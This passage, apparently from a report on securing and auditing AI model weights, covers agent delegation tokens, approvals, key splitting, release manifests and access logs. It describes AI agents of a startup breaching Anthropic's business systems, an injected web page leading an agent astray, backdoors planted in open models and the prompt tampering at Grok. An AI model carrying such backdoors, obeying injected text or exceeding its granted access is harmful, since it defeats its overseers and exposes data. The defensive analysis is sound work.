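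One defense is to tie each token to a secret key in the laptop and require a fresh signature with every request. A copied token then fails on any other machine. But malware on Maya's laptop could still send requests, and the log would show her account on her device.

Shared accounts hide who took an action, even when no password has been stolen. If twelve administrators use one password, the log can only narrow the action to those twelve, and each can deny it. Companies often keep a shared account for emergencies, when the normal login system is down. They can tie each use to one person by keeping the password in a vault that releases it to one named administrator at a time and changes it after each use. This works only if nobody can log in to the account without going through the vault.

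### Jobs and agents that act for someone

Companies can eliminate most shared passwords, but they still need service accounts because programs read weights when nobody is at the keyboard. Suppose a researcher submits an evaluation job at 18:00 and goes home. The scheduler starts it at 01:00 under a machine identity called eval-runner. The job loads a checkpoint and starts an AI agent, which calls a tool that reads a second checkpoint for comparison. The storage log shows that eval-runner read two files. If forty researchers can submit jobs as eval-runner, any of them might be responsible.

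The following fields would let an investigator trace the second read back to Maya:

| Field | Value in this case | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person answerable | Maya's account | Which of forty researchers to ask |
| Login session | The one in which she submitted the job | Whether the job came from her own laptop |
| Job number | This run of the evaluation | Which of her jobs read the file |
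| Machine identity | eval-runner | Which service account had the permission |
| Agent | Its own identifier and model version | Whether the agent or the job's fixed code acted |
| Parent request | The agent's call to the tool | What led to the read |
| Permission passed on | Read one named checkpoint until 03:00 | Whether the agent went beyond its task |

The system that issues credentials has to fill in these fields. If the agent filled them in, a faulty or manipulated agent could enter anyone's name.

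*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a program trade one token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only Maya, so the storage system can't tell the agent from her. With delegation, the token names Maya as the subject and the agent in a separate actor field. If the agent passes the work to a tool, the tool's token can name the tool as the current actor and list the agent and eval-runner as earlier ones. But systems that follow the standard ignore earlier actors when they decide whether to grant access. An investigator could therefore see afterwards that a suspicious program was in the middle of the chain, but the storage system couldn't refuse the request for that reason.

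Newer work extends this to AI agents. Under a draft submitted to the IETF in 2025, the user would consent to a particular agent, and the token would then record both of them. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST proposed a project on agent identity and asked for comments on questions including how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. Its proposal to build on existing standards such as OAuth seems sensible, because much of the difficulty lies in applying them at every handover. If one tool swaps the delegated token for its own service account, Maya's name disappears from every later log entry.

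Permissions also need to narrow with each delegation. If Maya may read 200 checkpoints and the agent needs only one, giving the agent her full token needlessly exposes the other 199.

Even a complete chain doesn't establish who was responsible. An agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions to fetch another checkpoint. The records would then lead back to Maya, who never asked for that. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, raised a similar problem in Fox Business' *Anthropic anticipates AI virtual employees coming in next year, security leader says*. He expected AI "virtual employees" with their own accounts and passwords, and asked who would be responsible for one that had run for a couple of weeks and then hacked its company's systems. A company can at least decide this in advance by naming a person responsible for each agent and recording that person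 separately from whoever gave the agent its latest instruction.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

Companies also give the software they buy access to their systems. A sales or personnel application may have a standing credential that lets it read customer records or staff messages, and its security depends partly on the vendor.

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used this kind of software to get into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral's staff first tried for several days without success. Its AI agents then found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Cathedral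 reported the intrusion in October 2026 through Anthropic's bug bounty program.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was and how Cathedral behaved. Cathedral presented the intrusion as a warning that flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organizations. It says it minimized its access to data, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post article. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and saw contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. In Anthropic's view, Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

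Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that the company cut off access the same day. This suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. Records could show what the agents did only if they distinguish the agents from the applications they connected through. If the agents used an application's own credential, for example, Anthropic's logs might show only the application's name. Cathedral has not named the vendors, for security reasons. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software better.

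A developer may log its own employees' actions thoroughly and still depend on a supplier's supplier to know who is using a credential. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces unauthorized use of a restricted Anthropic model to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for model companies, and that breach to another at LiteLLM, a software supplier.

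### A rule that depended on nationality

A genuine credential sometimes lacks the fact that a rule depends on. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Three days later, after the government had learned of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

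Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. The company later explained why in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

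An ordinary customer account records an email address, the network address of each login and usually a payment card. None of these shows nationality, and knowing a user's location doesn't help when the rule also covers foreigners in the United States. Even a passport isn't enough, because the export rules do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A Brazilian with a green card could therefore have used Fable 5 while a Brazilian on a student visa could not, and their passports would not show the difference.

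Business customers faced the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies might need controls on internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a restricted model, because a foreign employee could be using the model through them. A service account doesn't show the nationality of the person using it, so a company could comply only if it could trace each request to that person.

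Nationality was also a poor predictor of theft. Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, according to Mint, so this rule would not have covered him when he copied Google's files.

The government first relaxed the order on June 26, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of organizations "and their foreign national employees", and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This was much easier to check, because Anthropic had to know only which organization an account belonged to. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

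The order's legality is doubtful. The export rules require a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review argues that using a model over the internet probably doesn't count as one because the user never sees the weights. Letting employees work directly with the weights probably does count as a release.

### What closer identification costs

Anthropic could collect more identity documents. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* describes a clause in the company's privacy policy that requires users to upload a government ID "in certain circumstances" to prove their age or identity. The clause caused an outcry. Gizmodo thought the checks were unlikely to bring Fable 5 back, and a US driver's license usually doesn't show citizenship.

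Checking everyone would produce many errors. Anthropic wrote that the June order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If it checked 100 million users and the check was wrong for one in a thousand, it would misclassify 100,000 people. Thieves also target stored documents. In 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach involving an outside support company might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. A user who passes the check can still lend the account to someone else.

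Developers can reduce the privacy loss by having a separate company check a user's document and issue a signed statement that the user is eligible, without giving their name. The developer never holds the document, but it also can't identify the user if the account is later misused. This method is therefore better suited to enforcing rules about who may use a model than to investigating misuse. Keeping users' data has drawbacks even without an ID check. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it acknowledges that this is a real drawback for customers.

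The case for close identification is much stronger for employees who can read weights, because there are far fewer of them and each can do far more damage. But the records kept on them are also more intrusive. Google combined badge times and locations, network addresses and login records in one database. Data like this can help catch a thief, but it also lets a manager see who arrives late or leaves early every Friday for religious services.

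Deleting the records quickly would protect staff privacy but remove evidence that investigators may need. If Google had kept transfer logs for only 12 months, it would have lost the records of about the first seven months of Ding's uploads by the time it searched his history. A reasonable compromise is to keep records of access to weights for years and delete routine badge records much sooner. A company can also log staff numbers instead of names and have a separate team keep the list matching numbers to names. Security analysts can then look for unusual behavior without learning whose it is until they have a reason to ask.

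## Approvals and divided keys for moving weights and releasing models

A rule that a colleague had to approve each transfer might have stopped Linwei Ding, whereas better identification would not have. Under this kind of rule, called dual authorization, one person can act only if a second person approves. Developers now describe versions of it both for copying weights and for changing the model that users receive.

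### A request to copy weights

Suppose Maya wants to copy a checkpoint to another cluster. At 14:00 she submits a request that names the file, the destination and her reason. The system checks that she is eligible to ask and forwards the request to the people who may approve it, excluding Maya. Tom reads it and signs his approval with his hardware key. The system then issues Maya a credential that allows this one copy and expires at 15:00.

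The approval should cover exactly what Maya is going to do. If Tom approves an hour's access to the storage system, she can copy every checkpoint in it. If his screen shows only a ticket number, he can't tell what he is approving. Software can't verify Maya's reason, but Tom can ask her team, and an investigator can check later whether the experiment she described ran.

Automatic expiry is useful because people rarely ask to have their permissions removed. If 40 researchers each need the weights for one hour a week but keep permanent access, an intruder who steals any one of their logins can read the weights at any time. With one-hour grants, an average of about 0.24 grants are open at any moment (40 hours of access in a 168-hour week), so the intruder will usually have to request a new grant and deceive an approver.

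Approvers who see dozens of harmless requests a week may stop reading them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, suggest testing the filters that screen training data by planting malicious samples that a working filter should catch. A company could similarly test its approvers by occasionally sending them requests they should refuse.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes much the same procedure. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The procedure was part of the security standard Anthropic activated in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4.

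That standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore did not claim to be protected against the employees who go through the two-person procedure. The procedure still helps against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, the benefit Anthropic emphasized. The company acknowledged that it was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Its practice may have changed since, because it has revised the underlying policy several times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

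An approval system also restrains only the people who have to go through it. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and argued that this included teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If a cloud company's administrator can read the storage from beneath Anthropic's software, they can do so without the approver receiving a request.

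Other laboratories have published less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logging, but gives no number of approvers or time limit. In August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds all the time, in its research environment. It did so after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

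Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a higher level of security once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and that level "may include" measures "designed to prevent unilateral access". For models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it recommends a lower level. Its examples for that level include background checks and a team dedicated to insider risk, but not a second approver. Google considers its baseline controls sufficient against misuse by insiders at present.

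RAND, a US research organization, grades the protection of weights from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI among others, sets out what SL5 would require and contains the strictest approval rule. It adopts NIST's dual authorization rule and adds that at least one participant in any operation on weights must be a custodian, someone who has passed the highest of five levels of vetting. A company may enforce the rule with an approval system or by dividing a key. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected network, partly because a company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The draft describes what Thiergart and colleagues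 want laboratories to be able to achieve by 2028 or 2029, not what any company does now.

### Splitting a key among three people

Whoever controls the software that runs an approval system can skip the approval. Dividing a decryption key among several people avoids this, because no single person can decrypt the model weights.

Dividing a key by cutting it into pieces reveals too much of it to each holder. If two people each hold half of a 16-digit code, either of them has to guess only the other eight digits, which leaves 100 million possibilities instead of 10 quadrillion.

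In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret so that one share alone reveals nothing about it. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder gets a different point on the line, and it takes two points to determine the line. The arithmetic here is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 12 becomes 1 and −4 becomes 7.

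Let the secret be 7 and let the computer that divides it pick a random slope, here 5. The share of holder number x is 7 + 5x:

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 0 |

Any two holders can recover the secret, working modulo 11. Holders 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 6 − 1 = 5, then subtract the slope from holder 1's share to get the secret, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope, 0 − 6 = −6, which is 5, and subtract it twice from holder 2's share to get 6 − 10 = −4, which is again 7. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so the difference between their shares, 0 − 1 = −1, or 10, is twice the slope. The slope is therefore 5, and 1 − 5 again gives 7.

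Working alone, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 1, modulo 11. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 0 fits a slope of 1, and a secret of 7 fits a slope of 5. The computer chose the slope at random from all eleven values, so every secret is still equally likely, just as it is for someone with no share. Neither more computing power nor the kind of mathematical advance that could break RSA would help holder 1 find the secret.

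Real systems do the same arithmetic with a prime number larger than any possible key. To require three holders instead of two, they replace the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

The weak point is the computer on which the holders combine their shares. It has to assemble the whole key, so an administrator who controls it can copy the key and use it later without the holders. The computer that created the shares poses the same risk. When a holder leaves the company, nobody can stop them from keeping their share, so the others have to create a new set and destroy enough of the old shares that nobody can combine two of them.

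### Requiring approvals for a key that stays whole

A developer can instead keep the whole key inside a hardware security module, which never releases it, so nobody assembles the key on an ordinary computer. The module could, for example, require signatures from two of five approvers before each use, and it can record every use separately. When an approver leaves, an administrator only has to remove them from a list.

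However, all five approvers depend on one device. Anyone who can exploit a flaw in its firmware or change its rules can bypass all five approvals. Key shares kept in separate safes have no single point of failure until the holders bring them together. Some systems combine the advantages by having each holder compute part of a signature from their own share, which produces the full signature without anyone assembling the key.

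Neither arrangement controls what happens after decryption. Passing terabytes of weights through a security module would be slow, so the module normally unlocks only the key that decrypts the weights and sends it to the machine that will run the model. That machine can then decrypt the weights without further approval, so some companies release the key only after the hardware has attested to the software it is running.

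### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose each of five key holders has a 5 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, whether an attacker bribes them, threatens them or steals their share. If the holders are independent, the chance that none is compromised is 0.95^5, or 77.4 percent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 22.6 percent. The chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4, or 20.4 percent, which leaves 2.3 percent, after rounding, for two or more. Requiring two holders instead of one cuts the risk tenfold.

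A higher requirement also makes it easier for the company to lock itself out. The last column of this table assumes that each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of losing their share or being unreachable when the company needs it:

| Holders required, out of five | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
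| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The small numbers in the middle column depend on the holders being compromised independently, which an ordinary company doesn't ensure. All five holders probably use laptops that one team manages with one piece of software, and whoever controls that software can install malware on every laptop. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking it over and thereby gaining all five shares. The risk then rises from 2.3 to 3.2 percent when two holders are required, and from 0.12 to 1.1 percent when three are. Requiring more than three barely helps, because the risk is still 1 percent with all five.

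A shared administrator has the same effect. If one help desk employee can reset the logins of Tom and a second approver and register new security keys for them, that employee can approve a request as both of them.

A shared chain of command is harder to fix with technology, because approvers who have the same boss may all comply with an urgent order. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. A company can reduce these risks by choosing approvers from different reporting lines, managing their devices separately and barring any one administrator from resetting two of their accounts. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to equipment by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between facilities,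 so that a flaw in one supplier's product isn't enough to expose the data.

NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Rotation disrupts a standing arrangement between two people, but it also increases the number of people who hold approval power during the year. It works best when a company withdraws each person's power as their turn ends.

### Lost keys and emergencies

Losing a share can be as damaging as having one stolen. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not decrypt the results of its leadership election because decryption required key shares from all three trustees, and one had lost his. The association reran the election and changed the requirement to two of three. A developer that lost the only key to its encrypted weights would have to repeat the training run, which would cost much more than rerunning an election.

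Requiring a second approval can delay the response to an emergency. If a model is leaking customers' data at 03:00 and the second approver is asleep, waiting may be worse than letting one engineer act. In its text on dual authorization, NIST tells organizations to consider the danger of delay when public safety requires an immediate response.

Requiring two people to start something but only one to stop it removes most of the conflict. Shutting down a server or freezing a release rarely helps a thief. OpenAI applies similar logic when monitoring its research. When its system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. A disgruntled employee could still abuse the power to stop by halting an expensive training run, but the company can restart the run from a checkpoint,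 whereas it can't recall stolen weights.

Some emergencies do need positive action, such as restoring a failed login system, and companies keep special accounts for them. Such an account can undo the protections in the table above. If it lets one person read the weights, and that person has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the overall risk is at least 5 percent, however many approvals the normal route requires. Few emergencies require exporting the weights, so a company can let the emergency account restore service but not export them. Using the account should also trigger an alarm that the user can't silence.

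### From a reviewed change to a running model

Someone can cause a harmful release by putting a file into a system, without stealing one. In one version, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack, an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate weights with it. Google's framework covers unauthorized modification as well as theft, because either can remove a model's safeguards.

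A release begins when an engineer proposes a change and a colleague who understands that part of the system reviews it. For repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires additional reviews on some changes, assigns critical parts to designated teams and requires engineers to sign each change cryptographically. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. This saves time, but if Claude also wrote the change, author and reviewer may miss the same flaws.

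Next, a build server assembles the release, because engineers who did this on their own laptops could add something after the review. The server collects the weights, code, system prompt and settings and writes a manifest, which lists each file and its hash. A hardware module signs the manifest.

Two people then approve the release. Their approval should refer to the hash of the manifest rather than a name such as "latest", because someone could later attach that name to different files. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording who approved the release, what testing took place and how the model is supposed to behave.

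Finally, the serving machine hashes the files it has received and does not start if the hashes differ from those in the approved manifest. It must also check that the manifest is the one currently approved, because older releases have valid signatures too, and an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw.

At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a 2-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes, so a machine can't repeat the check for every request. Banerjee and Aarne suggest periodic checks, ideally through a hardware channel, since an administrator who controls the serving machine might otherwise make its software report the expected hash. They consider training much harder to protect, because the weights change constantly and have no fixed hash to be compared with.

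Testing how a model behaves can't replace these checks. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports on guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that download published models. It advises them to use the signature to confirm that they have the developer's published file before testing the model's behavior, and to record any unsigned model as an open risk. The article also describes two experiments. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen model, which leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared in its input. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. Behavioral tests could miss either backdoor, but comparing the file's hash with the original's would expose both immediately.

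### The changes to Grok's prompt

An incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows why the manifest has to include the system prompt. In February 2025, users of its chatbot Grok found an instruction in the system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change without asking colleagues to confirm it. The company reversed the change.

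On May 14, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI announced that someone had modified the account's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but an employee could circumvent it, so it relied on compliance more than on a barrier that would block unapproved changes.

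Nobody had to alter the model in either case, so a check of the weights would have found the same hash throughout, even though millions of people could see the difference in Grok's answers. A prompt is a short piece of text that can be copied and replaced in a moment, and many more employees may have a legitimate reason to edit it than to handle weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor already hidden in the weights.

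After the May incident, xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and began publishing its prompts. Outsiders can read the prompts xAI says it uses, but to confirm that Grok runs on them, someone would still have to compare their hashes with those of the prompts on the serving machines.

In a further failure in July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update to code that fed material to the chatbot. The update was active for 16 hours, and the company did not describe it as unauthorized. Requiring two approvers can stop one employee from acting alone, but both may approve a change whose effects neither foresees.

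NIST's dual authorization rule, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires two qualified people to approve and implement changes to whichever parts of a system the organization selects. Both must be able to judge whether a change correctly carries out what was approved. A developer could apply the rule to its prompts. If it selects its weights but omits its prompts, filters and traffic settings, it can comply fully and still leave one employee able to change what every user sees.

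### Who can change the approval rules

The approval rules also belong on that list. Suppose copying weights requires approval from three of five people, and Dana administers the approval system. At 02:00 she lowers the requirement to one, approves a request from a second account that she controls, and copies the weights. By 03:00 she has restored the rule, so the settings look normal. All five approvers are honest and their keys are safe, but none of them was asked to approve the copy.

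Dana could also make a less noticeable change, such as adding an account to the list of approvers, extending a one-hour grant to a year, or exempting a service account that runs backups. If she has the same 5 percent chance of being compromised as anyone else, the risk of theft is at least 5 percent, about 40 times the 0.12 percent the company calculated for three approvers out of five.

A developer can require two people to approve any change to the rules, neither of whom benefits from it. It can also delay changes that reduce the number of required approvals, for example by 24 hours, and notify every approver so that any of them has time to object. Stricter rules can take effect immediately, because they don't help a thief. These measures fail if someone can edit the database that stores the rules, so its administrators need the same restrictions. Some hardware modules can permanently fix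 a key's rules when they create the key. Nobody can then change the rules, but the company can't use the key if too many approvers leave.

However many layers of approval a company adds, someone has the authority to decide the rules. At OpenAI, executive leadership and several safety, security and legal officers may propose updates to its governance framework. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which leaves unclear whether either can refuse them. The company has committed to publishing the changes and its reasons within 30 days of an update. Outsiders might therefore learn of a weaker policy a month after it took effect, and the published changes would not show whether an administrator had altered the approval software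 for an hour.

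## What the access records must contain

An investigator could discover Dana's brief change to the approval rule only if some system recorded it when she made it. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which systems keep records, what each entry contains and how long to keep it.

### Where the evidence comes from

A log covers only the actions that pass through the system keeping it, so each asset needs several.

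| Asset | Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scheduler log | Which account started a job, on which chips and for how long | Programs an administrator starts without the scheduler |
| Training compute | Chip and power readings | How busy each chip was | What the chip was computing, and for whom |
| Weights | Storage log | Which account read, changed or deleted a file | Reads from beneath the storage software |
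| Weights | Key-use log | Each request to unlock the weights | What happened to the weights after decryption |
| Weights | Network log | How much data left a machine and where it went | The content, if the sender encrypted it |
| Release pipeline | Code and approval history | Who wrote, reviewed and approved a change | Edits made directly on a serving machine |
| Release pipeline | Configuration and serving logs | Which model, prompt and filters each machine loaded | Whether the change was a mistake |
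| Site | Door log and cameras | Whose badge opened a door, and who walked through | What the person did at a machine |
| Site | Console log | Commands given at the machine itself | Someone pulling out a storage drive |

The key-use log is especially valuable for weights because it has far fewer entries than the storage log and can be kept on hardware that storage administrators don't control. Comparing the two logs also helps. If someone read the encrypted weights but nobody requested the key, whoever read them can't use them yet. A key request without a matching read is more worrying, because someone may already have an encrypted copy elsewhere.

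Doors with badge logs also need cameras, because someone other than the badge's owner may be using it, as when a colleague used Linwei Ding's badge. RAND recommends combining badge systems, guards and surveillance in a list of controls for protecting weights.

The access records must also cover management consoles, which are easy to overlook. Most servers contain a small management computer with its own network connection and login, which can restart the server or load a different operating system. The server's ordinary logs don't record what someone does through this computer. Developers that rent machines leave much of this to the cloud company, but some are taking on more of it. By October 2026, Anthropic had added goals for the physical security of data centers and for platform security, because it was building its own data centers and running more software directly on the hardware.

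To detect private use of a model by insiders, a developer also has to record its own staff's prompts and the model's answers.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose Tom approves Maya's request to copy a checkpoint to another cluster, and she starts the copy at 14:12. A complete entry in the storage log might contain the following:

| Field | Value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,211,907 | The entry's place in the log, so that a missing number stands out |
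| Start and end | 14:12:05 to 14:38:45 | When the copying took place, if the clock was right |
| Action and result | Read, completed | The system sent the file and did not refuse the request |
| File | Checkpoint 310 and its hash | Exactly which weights, even if someone later renames the file |
| Amount sent | 2,000,000,000,000 bytes | The whole file left the storage system |
| Account and session | Maya's account, login of 13:55 | Whose credential the request used |
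| Requesting machine | Transfer server 3 and its certificate | Which machine asked for the file |
| Destination | Cluster B and its network address | Where the system sent the file |
| Approval | Request 7714, approved by Tom at 14:06, valid until 15:00 | A second person's credential approved this particular copy |
| Key use | Entry 90,415 in the security module's log | Which unlocking of the key belongs to this copy |
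| Recorded by | Storage server 12 and its software version | Which machine to examine if the entry looks wrong |

NIST's general rule on the content of audit records requires only the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved. A log could meet that rule and still omit the hash, the amount sent and the approval, which an investigator would need to tell Maya's authorized copy from a theft.

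Clock errors can make an honest person look guilty. If the storage server's clock is ten minutes slow, Maya's copy appears to start at 14:02, four minutes before Tom approved it. Every machine that keeps logs therefore needs to set its clock from the same source.

Each record should include the amount of data sent because a thief can copy a file in pieces. Someone who takes 1 percent of the weights each day has all of them after 100 days, and no single transfer looks large. The server should also write one entry when a transfer starts and another when it ends. If it writes only at the end, a thief can break the connection at 99 percent and leave no entry.

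The log should also record refused requests, since an intruder may try several accounts before finding one that works. It must not contain credentials, because an intruder who read the log could use them, as happened with Okta's support files. An entry should identify Maya's session by a number and leave out the token.

### Why entries go missing

Many cloud customers have no record of who read their files. By default, Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, records administrative actions, such as changing who may read a storage area, but not reads of individual files. To record those, the customer has to turn on what Amazon calls data events, for which it charges extra. Google Cloud always records administrative changes, but for most of its services, including file storage, the customer has to turn on the data access log. A developer who kept the default settings could see who gave an account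 permission to read the weights, but not whether the account then read them.

The defaults suit ordinary customers, whose applications may read millions of small files an hour, but they make little sense for model weights. If 500 servers each load a model once a day in 1,000 pieces, they produce 500,000 log entries a day. At 1 kilobyte each, a year's entries total about 183 gigabytes, less than a tenth the size of the 2-terabyte model. Amazon has long charged 10 cents per 100,000 entries, which comes to 50 cents a day.

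Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* check whether a developer has policies on matters such as audit logging in cloud machine learning pipelines. A developer can have a logging policy but leave logging switched off, so it is worth reading a test file and checking that the log recorded the access.

Administrators can also bypass the storage system's log, which records only the requests that system receives. Someone who controls the underlying machine can read the disk directly, take a snapshot of the whole machine or copy a backup without leaving an entry in that log. On a serving machine, an administrator can copy the decrypted weights from memory. Each of these routes needs its own log, and some of those logs belong to the cloud company. Google, for example, offers some customers Access Transparency, a log of when Google staff access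 their content.

A log can also stop working. If the log server runs out of space, the storage system must either refuse requests or serve them without recording them. Most companies prefer to keep their services running, so an attacker can flood the log and then copy the weights without being recorded. A reasonable compromise is to let serving machines continue with the model already in memory but refuse new reads of the weights until logging works again.

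Some gaps in access records are deliberate. In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades nine AI companies, Google DeepMind said it does not log the prompts of outside evaluators who test its models before release, or the answers they get, to protect the evaluators' intellectual property. The policy is sensible for the evaluators, but an insider who gained access to an evaluator's account could use an unreleased model without leaving a record of the prompts. Login and computing records would still show when the account was active.

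### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023, a hacking group linked to China began reading email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), shows how much depended on which logs existed.

The group had a secret key that Microsoft issued in 2016 and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft used the key to sign session tokens, so the group could forge a token for any user. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open government and business mailboxes too.

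The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had bought a premium license that included a log of mailbox access, and its staff had written an alert for unusual entries. Few if any of the other victims had the license. Microsoft turned on the logging for them after the discovery, but it could not supply entries for the weeks when the group was reading their mail. The CSRB recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum level of audit logging by default and at no extra charge. That would help, although the board also heard that few organizations analyzed the mailbox log in detail.

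Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) presented the most probable one. In this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, which contained the key. Staff then moved the snapshot to an internet-connected network, where the group reached it through an engineer's account. But Microsoft acknowledged that its log retention policies had left it without logs showing specific evidence of the theft. In March 2024 it added that it had found no snapshot containing the key. Its leading hypothesis is still a mistake of this general kind.

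Because of the missing logs, the CSRB could not rule out that the group had taken other keys as well. The start of the email intrusion is also uncertain, because Microsoft's standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. The company gave May 15 as the date, but the board heard that the group may have begun earlier.

The group signed its tokens on its own computers, so Microsoft's signing system had no record of them. Investigators recognized the forgeries because the mail system had received tokens that Microsoft's identity system had never issued.

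### A register of every copy

Copied weights create the same problem as the copied key, because the original storage system cannot record their use on another machine.

This applies to authorized copies too. After Maya's transfer, cluster B keeps its own log of who reads the checkpoint. An investigator who looks only at the original storage log will find one approved read at 14:12 and miss the 50 people who can open the file on cluster B. Developers therefore need a register of every copy of the weights, so that investigators know which logs to collect.

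An entry for Maya's copy would give its hash, its location, the copy it came from, the person responsible for it, the key that unlocks it, the log that covers it and the deadline for deleting it. When the deadline comes, the register should record who deleted the copy and who checked the backups.

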